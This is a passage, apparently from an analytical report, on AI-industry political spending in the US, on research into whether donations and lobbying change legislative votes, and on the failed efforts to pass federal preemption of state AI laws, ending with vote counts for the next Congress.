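Public First Action, the nonprofit on the other side, creates a similar gap. When it gives money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC has to name the nonprofit as its donor, but not the nonprofit's own donors. Anthropic announced its gifts, but the donors behind the other half of the group's reported $80 million can stay anonymous. Readers of the filings also can't confirm that the group kept Anthropic's money out of elections, as Anthropic says it must, because a tax return doesn't show how each gift was spent.

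### How $125 million raised became $50 million filed

Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. Both figures covered its whole network, including nonprofits, while the $50.3 million in its FEC filing covered only the main super PAC.

Direct gifts to the affiliates close very little of the gap. Conway's $500,000 and the $250,000 that Joe Lonsdale's company gave American Mission bring the three super PACs' receipts to about $51 million. Leading the Future's transfers to the other two aren't counted again because they are already included in the $50.3 million.

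About $74 million remains, some of which may be donations to nonprofits. The rest may be pledges, which a super PAC doesn't report as receipts until the money arrives.

The cash figures suggest that the $125 million total included pledges. The network claimed to have $70 million left, so it had either spent the other $55 million or not yet received it. Its super PACs had spent very little by then. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found that they and their affiliated groups still had $49.6 million, nearly as much as the super PACs had raised. Unless the nonprofits spent roughly $50 million in a few months, some donors had probably not yet paid.

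The network named the firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity among its main donors for 2025, but the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave all but $300,000 of the main committee's receipts. Most of any large gift from either company must therefore have gone elsewhere in the network or arrived later.

### Common mistakes in reading the filings

- **Treating a lobbying total as spending on AI laws.** Bloomberg Government counted almost $130 million in AI-related income for lobbying firms in 2025, but the firms don't have to divide their fees by issue. Its search terms also included "autonomous vehicles" and "augmented reality".
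- **Assuming that a company opposes the bills it lists.** As Exame points out, listing an issue doesn't reveal whether a company supports or opposes each part of a bill. A researcher has to look at its public positions and at documents from that particular debate.
- **Adding a trade group's spending to its members'.** A company's total should already include its share of the trade group's lobbying. Issue One's $41.8 million total combines companies with trade groups, so it may count some dues twice. The two groups it names, TechNet and NetChoice, spent only $500,000 between April and June, so the effect is small.
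- **Mixing up periods.** A subheading on Issue One's page gives the $41.8 million as spending from April to June, but the text gives it as the total from January to June. The text must be right, because the page's average of just over $230,000 a day works only for six months.
- **Searching under one company name.** Bloomberg Government combines three registrants to get Google's spending and two to get OpenAI's. Axios put Google's spending at $2.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One put that of its parent, Alphabet, at $5.3 million in the second. Before reporting a sharp rise, a researcher should check that both counts include the same registrants.
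- **Looking only at groups that focus on AI, or only at federal records.** The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, as well as their $25 million to Leading the Future. Meta's committee for California races reports to the state, so a search of FEC filings would miss it.
- **Taking the absence of a filing as proof that nobody was paid.** The defence company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. The firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so neither has to disclose the fees.

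## Testing whether the money changed votes

Filings can show that a company gave money to a legislator who later voted as it wanted, but not how she would have voted without the money. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. In Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?*, the economist Jörg Spenkuch gives the example of energy companies that donated to Donald Trump. Trump had strongly supported the energy industry from the start of his candidacy, so he might have made the decision that looked like repayment even without their donations.

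### How donations can match votes without changing them

Suppose 100 legislators vote on an audit bill. Half distrust regulation, and 90% of them vote no. The other half favour regulation, and 20% of them vote no. A company that opposes the bill gives money to 45 legislators, most of whom distrust regulation, and the money changes no one's vote.

| Legislators | Received money | Of these, voted no | Received nothing | Of these, voted no |
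| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust regulation | 40 | 36 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Favour regulation | 5 | 1 (20%) | 45 | 9 (20%) |
| All | 45 | 37 (82%) | 55 | 18 (33%) |

Legislators who received money were more than twice as likely to vote no, but only because the company favored legislators who already leaned that way. Statisticians call this selection. Comparing legislators within each half removes this false effect, but a researcher studying a real legislature can't observe everyone's leanings as clearly.

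Kalla and Broockman point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose the company gives only to undecided legislators, and its money raises the share of them who vote no from 30% to 50%. Its committed allies receive nothing, and 90% of them vote no. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the donations lost the company votes.

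The vote may also cause the donation (reverse causation). If the company waited until after the vote and then donated to 40 of the 55 legislators who voted no, every recipient would have voted its way. A researcher who added up donations over a two-year election cycle could mistake those rewards for the reason the recipients voted no.

### Studies of recorded votes

Most researchers have compared legislators' votes with the money they received from PACs, adjusting for party and other influences. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 such studies. In about three quarters of the estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Two studies that compared the same legislators' votes over time had different results. A study of two banking votes found an effect in all six of its estimates, while a study of 35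 votes found one in only five of 50.

Ansolabehere and colleagues also ran a test on the US House from 1978 to 1994. The US Chamber of Commerce scores members from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way on 12 to 20 bills in each Congress. After adjusting for party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most two points higher. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points. When they compared the same member's scores across years, the effect of the $60,000 fell to about a tenth of a point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

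Comparing a member's votes over time removes the effect of any conviction she held throughout. But it misses the influence of a donor who gives her the same amount before every election, because there is no change in donations to compare with her votes.

Average effects can miss vote-buying too. A company that changed five of the House's 435 votes could win a close vote, but it would move the average by only about one percentage point. These studies also cover only capped PAC contributions, so they are weak evidence of what a legislator would do if a super PAC threatened her with an $8 million campaign.

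### Whether the richer side wins

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists studied the outcomes of policy fights instead of individual votes. For the book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they randomly selected 98 issues that groups were lobbying on in Washington and followed each one for four years. They gathered data on 2,221 major participants and interviewed more than 300 people, according to UNC Endeavors. The side with more resources got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource they counted, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

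Competition could explain this result even if money matters. When one side raises more money, the other has a reason to do the same, and their efforts may cancel out. Rich and poor groups also usually worked together on each side of an issue, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. If a wealthy company and a small charity want the same law, both win or both lose, which weakens any link between an organisation's wealth and its success.

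The study also counted each organisation's total lobbying and campaign spending, not what it spent on the issue in question. A company therefore can't use it to estimate what another $1 million spent on one AI bill would achieve.

The think tank PPI argues that the finding suggests taking part in lobbying is expensive, since both sides often have large resources. Groups that can't afford it may never appear in the sample. *Lobbying and Policy Change* itself warns that the lobbying community strongly reflects elite interests.

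Current law stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on about six in ten after four. Sides with committee chairs or similarly placed officials as allies did somewhat better, though those allies may have preferred to join campaigns likely to win.

Money may help a lobbyist indirectly. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (2013) describes a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists who worked on 77 issues. Having more money did not by itself make their organisations more successful, but it was associated with certain tactics and traits, some of which were associated with success. The survey does not establish that money caused the tactics and traits or the success.

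### An experiment on donors' access

Kalla and Broockman avoided the selection problem by randomly choosing which congressional offices learned about donations. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group called CREDO Action asked 191 House members' offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen people living near each office were ready to attend, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The emails called them "local campaign donors" in 64 offices and "local constituents" in the other 127.

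Eight of the 64 offices told about the donations (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). Roughly half the offices in each group offered some kind of meeting, so mentioning donations mainly affected how senior a person the visitors met.

Prior agreement can't explain this difference, because the emails were randomly assigned to offices. The size of the effect is uncertain, since only 11 offices offered such senior people. Some staff may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. But staff were never told that the visitors had given to that particular member, and Kalla and Broockman argue that large donors who know a politician personally probably receive at least as much special treatment.

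The experiment provides little evidence about votes. The House never voted on the bill, and equal proportions of the two groups co-sponsored it during the study, nine legislators in all.

In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states responded to public records requests. Donors did not appear to get better treatment. Officials generally have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet, so both results may be right.

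Access is worth little in itself, but it can help a group influence how legislators draft a bill and amend it in committee, as *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* explains. The AI bills provide some evidence of influence over wording, such as the amendments that weakened California's SB 53. But that evidence comes from a few bills, without a comparison group, and doesn't isolate the effect of money. The evidence that donations buy access to members of Congress is therefore stronger than the evidence that they buy amendments.

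### Whether companies gain when their candidates win

If donations earn companies valuable favours, their share prices should rise when the candidates they support win. Spenkuch, Anthony Fowler and Haritz Garro tested this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. As they explain in a research brief for the Cato Institute, they compared companies whose candidates barely won with those whose candidates barely lost. Such close races are largely decided by luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

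The two groups' share prices performed almost identically. The researchers found nearly the same result using changes in betting odds during Senate campaigns. They could rule out an average gain above 0.3% of a company's value for each additional winning candidate it had supported. For a company worth $100 billion, 0.3% is $300 million, so a $10,000 donation could still be an excellent investment with an effect too small for them to detect.

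Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found a much larger effect. He looked at close special elections to Congress, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. Shares in companies that had backed winners outperformed shares in companies that had backed losers by between 1.7% and 6.8%. Special elections are uncommon, so a few unusual races could have affected his estimate. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch's larger sample might instead have diluted a real effect by including less important offices, but they also found no effect when they looked only at Senate or governors' races.

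*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* supports their result with a different test, which examined share prices around key decisions on campaign finance rules. The decisions affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving but had no apparent effect on the companies' market value.

None of these tests isolates a single bill. They also don't work for a funder whose shares don't trade publicly, such as Andreessen Horowitz.

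### Looking for bought votes in close contests

A vote buyer has most reason to pay when a bill is slightly short of a majority. If buyers often buy the missing votes, bills should pass narrowly more often than they fail narrowly, and donations should be higher around the narrow passes. In *Vote Buying in the US Congress*, Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski (2019) looked for both patterns in 12,404 House votes between 1990 and 2014.

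Vote results just above the threshold for passing were about 1.85 times as common as results just below it. The ratio rose to about three in election years, when members need campaign money most. In other years, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

House members as a group also received about $190,000 more a day in the four weeks before and after a measure narrowly passed than when one narrowly failed. In election years, the extra money started arriving about ten days before the vote. More came between 15 and 24 days afterwards, which Matter and colleagues interpret as a reward for members who had voted as agreed.

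Party leaders could produce many of the narrow passes without vote-buying, by postponing votes they expect to lose. Matter and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain the extra donations. They found that most of the extra money went to members who voted yes, and that small individual donations, which are unlikely to be attempts to buy votes, did not rise in the same way. The pattern was strongest for bills on subjects such as agriculture and energy, where small, well-organised groups have a lot at stake.

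The study's main weakness is that it matched donations to votes only by date, so a dairy company's donation could count towards a vote on defence. Leaders who work hard to pass a close bill might also hold more fundraisers in the same weeks.

The statistics may look more certain than they are, because Matter and colleagues treated the 57 daily donation totals for each vote as separate observations, although votes held in the same week share most of those days. The study is good evidence that money and narrow passes are correlated in election years, but weaker evidence that the money caused those passes.

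These findings are compatible with the small effects in other studies. Money might sway a few wavering members in a few close votes and still have almost no effect on the average member's record or the average donor's share price. Even a real effect would not change the outcome for an AI bill that passes without opposition, as SB 315 did in the Illinois House.

### Bills that never reach a vote

Recorded votes may be the wrong place to look for influence, because they miss bills stopped earlier, such as Utah's HB 286, and changes to a bill's text, such as the removal of compulsory audits from SB 53.

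This objection is sound, but people can misuse it. If they treat a lost vote as proof that money works and a won vote as proof that it worked earlier, no result could count against the claim. Anyone who says money stopped a bill should therefore say who stopped it and when, and explain what that person would otherwise have done.

When one committee chair or speaker decides whether a bill advances, a researcher can compare bills instead of large groups of legislators. Suppose a chair held back eight of ten bills a company opposed, but only three of ten similar bills the company ignored. The difference would suggest influence if the bills had comparable support, costs and sponsors. The chair might still have disliked the eight for her own reasons, so the researcher would also need dated drafts and records of meetings.

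### A test for an AI bill

Suppose that a super PAC starts helping some legislators before a vote on an audit bill. A researcher could test its effect in five steps:

1. Record each legislator's position before the help began, using earlier votes, co-sponsorships, signed letters and public statements. Record it again at the vote and note who changed.
2. Find the date of each change, and add up what the legislator had received by then. Later money may have been a reward, but it can't have caused the change unless she expected it.
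3. List what else could have changed her mind, such as opinion polls in her district, instructions from party leaders, pressure from the White House or amendments to the bill.
4. Compare her with legislators who received nothing but belong to the same party, represent similar districts and started with the same position.
5. Repeat the comparison on a bill that the super PAC's funders don't care about. If the same legislators moved away from their colleagues on that bill too, something other than the funders' interest in AI probably explains it.

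The comparison group can considerably change the estimated effect of the help. In a hypothetical case, 12 of the 20 legislators who received help had supported the audit bill, but only six voted for it. Among 20 similar legislators who received nothing, support fell from 12 to nine. The bill would probably have lost three of the six votes anyway, so the best estimate is that the help changed the other three. With groups this small, chance could easily explain a difference of three votes.

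A researcher should also include legislators who kept their positions. If most of a senator's colleagues abandon a bill and she still supports it after receiving help, the money may have kept her from switching. The data should also include winning candidates who depart from a funder's position, as Byron Donalds did in Florida, because they are evidence against that funder's influence.

Threats are harder to test because they can affect legislators who receive no money and face no attack. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores may have frightened legislators in the comparison group, which would make the campaign's effect look smaller than it was. Kalla and Broockman compare overlooking such threats to judging the role of guns in robberies only by the shots fired. One solution is to compare legislators who face a primary soon with those who don't, such as US senators who aren't up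 for reelection until 2032.

The bills being compared must also have similar wording. In California, SB 53 won eleven more Assembly votes than SB 1047 had a year earlier, even though the super PAC Leading the Future had just launched. This doesn't prove that the super PAC had no effect, because SB 53 was a much weaker bill. If the FRONTIER Act's sponsors reintroduce it with similar text in the next Congress, a researcher could make a fairer comparison by checking which co-sponsors still in Congress sign on again and what help they received in between.

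None of the studies described here tests a vote on an AI bill. *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, a newsletter article cainhillier wrote before the 2026 midterms, applies some of the older research to AI lobbying without running a new test. It cites a study in which 81% of American advocates who defended current policy reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those who wanted change. The article concludes that industry groups have an advantage because they favour today's light regulation. They lose that advantage when they seek preemption, because they are then asking for change.

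## A worked case: the campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws

Since May 2025, supporters of preemption have tried six times to override state AI laws or to push states into dropping them. None of these attempts has produced a federal statute.

In the table, an "ordinary law" is one that needs 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president's signature.

| Attempt | What it needed | What supporters offered doubters | Result |
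| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May to July 2025 | A House majority, then 50 senators to keep it in the bill | Five years instead of ten, with exemptions | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Clause in the defence bill, late 2025 | Agreement among a few negotiators, then passage of the whole bill | No separate vote on preemption | Negotiators left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | The president's signature | Nothing; it threatened states' broadband money | In force, but overrides no state law by itself |
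| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | An ordinary law | General principles | No law |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June 2026 | An ordinary law | A three-year limit, with federal audits and safety plans | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | An ordinary law | A narrower override, then floor preemption | In committee at last confirmed report |

### The moratorium in the budget bill

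The House passed the ten-year moratorium on 22 May 2025 as one clause of a huge budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes the clause as barring states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". The clause also covered other AI systems and automated decisions. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the clause was there. The House vote is therefore weak evidence of what members thought of preemption.

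Supporters put the moratorium in the budget bill because the bill could pass the Senate by a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. An amendment to remove the moratorium would fail on a tie, so supporters needed 50 votes to keep it. If all 47 Democrats opposed it, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort with the White House's support. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also pressed for the moratorium. Children's safety groups and 17 Republican governors opposed it, as did 260 state lawmakers in an open letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

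Cruz concentrated on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. On 29 June they agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions would not have covered a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Children's advocates and some conservative activists attacked the deal, and Blackburn withdrew from it the next day.

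She then forced a vote on removing the whole clause (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Cruz himself voted with the majority. The only senator to vote against removal was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced that he would not run again.

### How a close contest can end 99 to 1

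The political scientist David King and the economist Richard Zeckhauser offer an explanation for lopsided defeats. A president or party leader who needs votes often asks a reluctant legislator to promise that she will vote with them if her vote is needed. King and Zeckhauser call this promise a vote option, after the financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later.

The leader gives the legislator something for promising her vote and more if he needs it. Suppose he has a one-in-two chance of needing it. He could offer her 10 units of help if she has to cast the vote, or 3 units now and another 4 if she has to cast it. Either offer is worth 5 units to her on average. The second involves smaller favours, which attract less attention, and lets the leader collect promises before his opponents organise.

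When the count is close, the leader calls in the promises and wins by a few votes. When he is too far behind for the promises to help, he has no reason to make his allies cast an unpopular vote. He releases them to vote as their constituents want, which makes the defeat larger.

King and Zeckhauser tested this on important congressional votes from 1975 to 1998. Presidents won about 60% of the votes on which they took a position, but 26 of the 34 (76%) House votes decided by six votes or fewer. In the House, they won by a median of 50 votes and lost by a median of 69. Postponed votes could explain part of this pattern, as with the close votes that Matter and colleagues studied, so it doesn't prove that leaders held vote options.

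In 1990, some House members waited to vote on a constitutional amendment to ban flag burning until its defeat was certain. The amendment needed two thirds of those voting, so 144 noes were enough to defeat it. When the 144th no was cast, 163 members had voted yes, 53% of the votes so far. Of the 124 members who voted after that, 91 (73%) voted yes. Many Democrats disliked the amendment but represented voters who wanted it. Once it was certain to fail, they could vote yes to please those voters without changing the Constitution.

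The moratorium vote partly fits. Once Blackburn left the deal, a Republican who kept supporting the clause would probably have annoyed governors and parents at home without saving it. Cruz, the clearest example, voted to remove the clause after spending weeks trying to save it. The 99 votes therefore don't measure how many senators opposed a moratorium before the deal collapsed, when the outcome depended on a few Republicans.

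But reports of the negotiations describe a bargain with one senator over wording, not a group of senators who had made conditional promises. King and Zeckhauser also expect their account to work best when opponents are not strongly organised, but these opponents were. Releasing reluctant allies also does not explain why committed supporters switched. Republican leaders may simply have wanted to end the dispute because the budget bill had so little support to spare, passing the Senate only 51 to 50 with the vice president breaking the tie. A dated list of how each Republican planned to vote as of 29 June would help to separate these explanations.

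*2026 AI Policy And Semiconductor Outlook* (Hecht, 2026) treats the vote as a sign of how contested preemption was even among Republicans. The governors' letter and Blackburn's reversal are better evidence of that division, because supporters and opponents of preemption voted the same way in the final count.

### The first defence bill

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans circulated new preemption language in November 2025. They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill. Senior members of the two armed services committees negotiate the final text of that bill with party leaders, and each chamber then votes on the whole package. To vote against preemption, a member would have had to vote against military pay as well.

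By this route, supporters of preemption need a few negotiators to agree to it, rather than a majority to vote for it on its own. But those negotiators can also stop the clause easily, because they can leave it out without a public vote. The defence bill needed Democratic support in the Senate, so adding a clause that most Democrats opposed could have put the rest of the bill at risk.

Opponents chose the right people to lobby. On 26 November, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers. It called the Senate's 99–1 vote a "clear, bipartisan message". The defeat may have been so large largely because supporters gave up, but it still gave opponents a strong argument a few months later.

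Congress left the clause out in December. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which carries a later letter from advocacy groups, attributes this to a revolt by state legislators, attorneys general and the public. Groups that fought the clause have an interest in describing its defeat that way. An account from the Republican negotiators would be better evidence, particularly of whether they dropped the clause because of the lobbying or because they expected to lose Democratic votes on the defence bill.

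### An executive order instead of a law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. State laws stay in force until a court blocks them (Farmer 2026, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*), so the order gave companies no immediate relief.

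The order provided for lawsuits against states and threatened to deny those with onerous laws their share of leftover federal broadband money, which Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) puts at about $21 billion in total. Technology companies welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The threat did not stop Illinois, Connecticut or California from enacting AI laws in 2026. It may have had more effect in Colorado, which rewrote its AI Act after lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado had postponed the act before Trump signed the order, so it might have rewritten the law anyway.

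After the White House's memo against Utah's HB 286, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March to object. They said they were "deeply concerned" about officials urging states to abandon such bills, according to Mondaq's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA welcomed the framework, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticised it as weak on protection. Several Republican state legislators were unwilling to wait for Congress. Angela Paxton of Texas told NPR that she would like a strong federal law, but that states must be able to legislate until one exists (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). A federal sponsor could negotiate with legislators who hold that position.

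### What the Great American AI Act offered

On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that offered more to people who wanted regulation. States would lose power for three years over how companies develop AI models, but would keep power over how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

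The draft also included provisions that had little to do with preemption. It provided $300 million over three years for the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, money for education and research on jobs, and protections for whistleblowers. It would also have extended until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported. A representative indifferent to AI might vote for a bill with a programme she wanted.

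Even with these additions, groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner, although one technology trade group had praised it. Trahan also risked conflict with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Route Fifty that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" (*Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026).

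More than 130 organisations signed a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that they accepted some of the draft's provisions, including workforce training and transparency for large developers, but argued that Congress could pass those separately. Including these provisions in the draft therefore did little to win the groups' support. They instead wanted a "strong federal floor" on which states could build, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026).

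### The letter from 203 state lawmakers

Two days earlier, 203 state lawmakers had sent Congress a letter asking it to reject the draft's preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that Brad Carson of Public First has also led, released the letter. ARI's role is a reason to treat the letter as part of an organised campaign, though the signers may sincerely hold the views in it.

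The letter, published by ARI (2026), argues that the clause would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That is only partly right, because Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists federal duties in the draft on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. The objection is stronger for state rules on matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, which those duties would not replace.

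Accounts also differed on how the clause would affect existing laws. The Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) claimed that it would bar states from writing or enforcing any law on developing AI models. The Washington Examiner reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315. An aide advising on the vote should check the bill text before relying on either account.

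The signers came from 42 states and both parties, but not in proportion to those states' votes in Congress. Vermont, which has one US representative, supplied 28 of the 203 names. California, Texas and Florida together have 118 House seats but supplied only one name, from California. The letter is good evidence that Republicans in many states opposed the clause, but a poor basis for predicting a vote in Congress.

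### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act replaced the broad freeze with a narrower clause. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, decide what AI their own agencies buy and enforce general laws. The clause targeted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

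Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill when Obernolte introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Anyone counting votes would therefore start with 12 public supporters, including Obernolte, and have to find the rest of the 218 votes the bill needed. Its actual support may have been higher, because many members vote for bills they have not co-sponsored.

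On 24 September, nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI "immediately" without overriding state laws (Steele, 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*). On 19 November, Trahan published the outline that turned Section 9(b) into floor preemption.

The change matches what the 130 organisations requested in June, but the request alone does not explain it. Democrats won control of both chambers sixteen days before Trahan published the outline, which changed whose votes the bill would need. Drafts and messages from before 3 November could show whether she had already planned the change.

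Under a floor, a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. It might gain a common minimum, but it would not get most of what it wanted from preemption. Officials and courts would also have to decide which state laws were stricter than the federal one. For example, a state might require more frequent audits but impose lower penalties, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about which law protected the public more.

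### This year's defence bill

The defence bill is the most obvious way left to pass preemption before this Congress ends in early January. In late November, the main AI dispute over the bill was about exports of advanced chips to China. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, says a separate House draft covers model safety and state laws.

Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An amendment by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, published by GovInfo, dealt with collaboration on AI security risks. Neither these efforts nor the chip proposals would override state safety laws. An aide should still search the final text for a preemption clause, because negotiators can add one without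 a separate vote.

### How well the pricing models fit

Supporters shortened the proposed override from ten years to five and then three, and narrowed it from almost all state AI laws to three subjects. This fits Snyder's model, in which a smaller change to current law should need fewer reluctant votes and cost less for each one. Under the model, votes also become more expensive when constituents care more. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

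The Senate fight over the moratorium also fits Groseclose and Snyder's explanation of why a small majority is easy to break. Supporters could lose only three of the 53 Republicans, so opponents needed to win over four. Blackburn's reversal shows the advantage of responding after the other side has made an offer.

Other predictions fit this campaign poorly. In the basic Groseclose–Snyder model, a buyer that can't afford to win makes no offer, but supporters of preemption kept trying after heavy defeats, and both sides lobbied throughout. A model in which nobody knows the result beforehand, such as Buzard and Saiegh's, describes this better.

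In the models, a payment to one legislator also has no effect on the others. But Cruz offered Blackburn changes to the text, which affected everyone else too. An exemption that wins a senator worried about musicians might lose one who wants a single national rule. Changes to the text can also reduce the buyer's own gain, as floor preemption does for companies that want relief from strict state laws.

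Analysts can't check these prices because lobbying reports don't divide spending by bill, private promises to senators don't appear in public filings, and CCIA's $600 billion estimate doesn't show what companies would pay. They can say that preemption became more expensive after the midterms, but not by how many dollars.

### Counting votes in the next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The count omits three House seats. The table assumes that every member votes and that members of the same party vote the same way.

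| Vote | Needed | If every Democrat votes yes | If every Republican votes yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House passage | 218 | 41 votes to spare | 45 Democrats needed |
| Senate, ending debate | 60 | 4 Republicans needed | 16 Democrats needed |
| Senate, final vote | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 5 votes to spare | 6 Democrats and the vice president needed |
| House, overriding a veto | 290 | 31 Republicans needed | Not needed if the president supports the bill |
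| Senate, overriding a veto | 67 | 11 Republicans needed | Not needed if the president supports the bill |

A Republican bill to override stricter state laws would need 45 House Democrats, or 42 if Republicans won all three missing seats. Candidates backed by the Leading the Future network won 41 races across both parties. Even if all 41 winners had been House Democrats who supported preemption, the network would still have to win over members it didn't help to elect.

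Those members may never get to vote on the bill, because Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, could keep it off the House floor, and Democratic committee chairs could stop it earlier. The budget route is also much harder for Republicans, because it needs a majority in each chamber and Democrats will control both. Opponents' cheapest way to stop broad preemption is therefore to keep the Speaker on their side.

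A Democratic bill with a federal floor could pass the House without Republican votes and would need only four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. But Trump could veto it, and an override would take the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. So his signature might be worth more to the bill's supporters than another 20 votes in the House.

That gives both sides something to trade. Democrats could offer some preemption if Trump accepted compulsory audits, which would bring the bill back towards the FRONTIER Act's July text. But they would risk losing members who insist on a floor, possibly including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will sit in the House.

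Lobbyists also don't yet know which committees will matter most. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats have re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee.

State governments may pass more laws while Congress decides. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained full control of six more states in November. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). More state laws would make preemption more valuable to companies, but would also give more members of Congress a law in their own state to defend.

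At the December panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year. Utah's Doug Fiefia was not confident of one either. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

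## Predicting what a disclosure rule does to the price of support

Public records show little of what either side offered individual legislators in the fight over preemption. A stricter disclosure rule could reveal some of this, but it could also change the price of a vote. The effect on price depends on whether the rule reveals how legislators voted, what someone offered them, or who paid.

### How legislators voted

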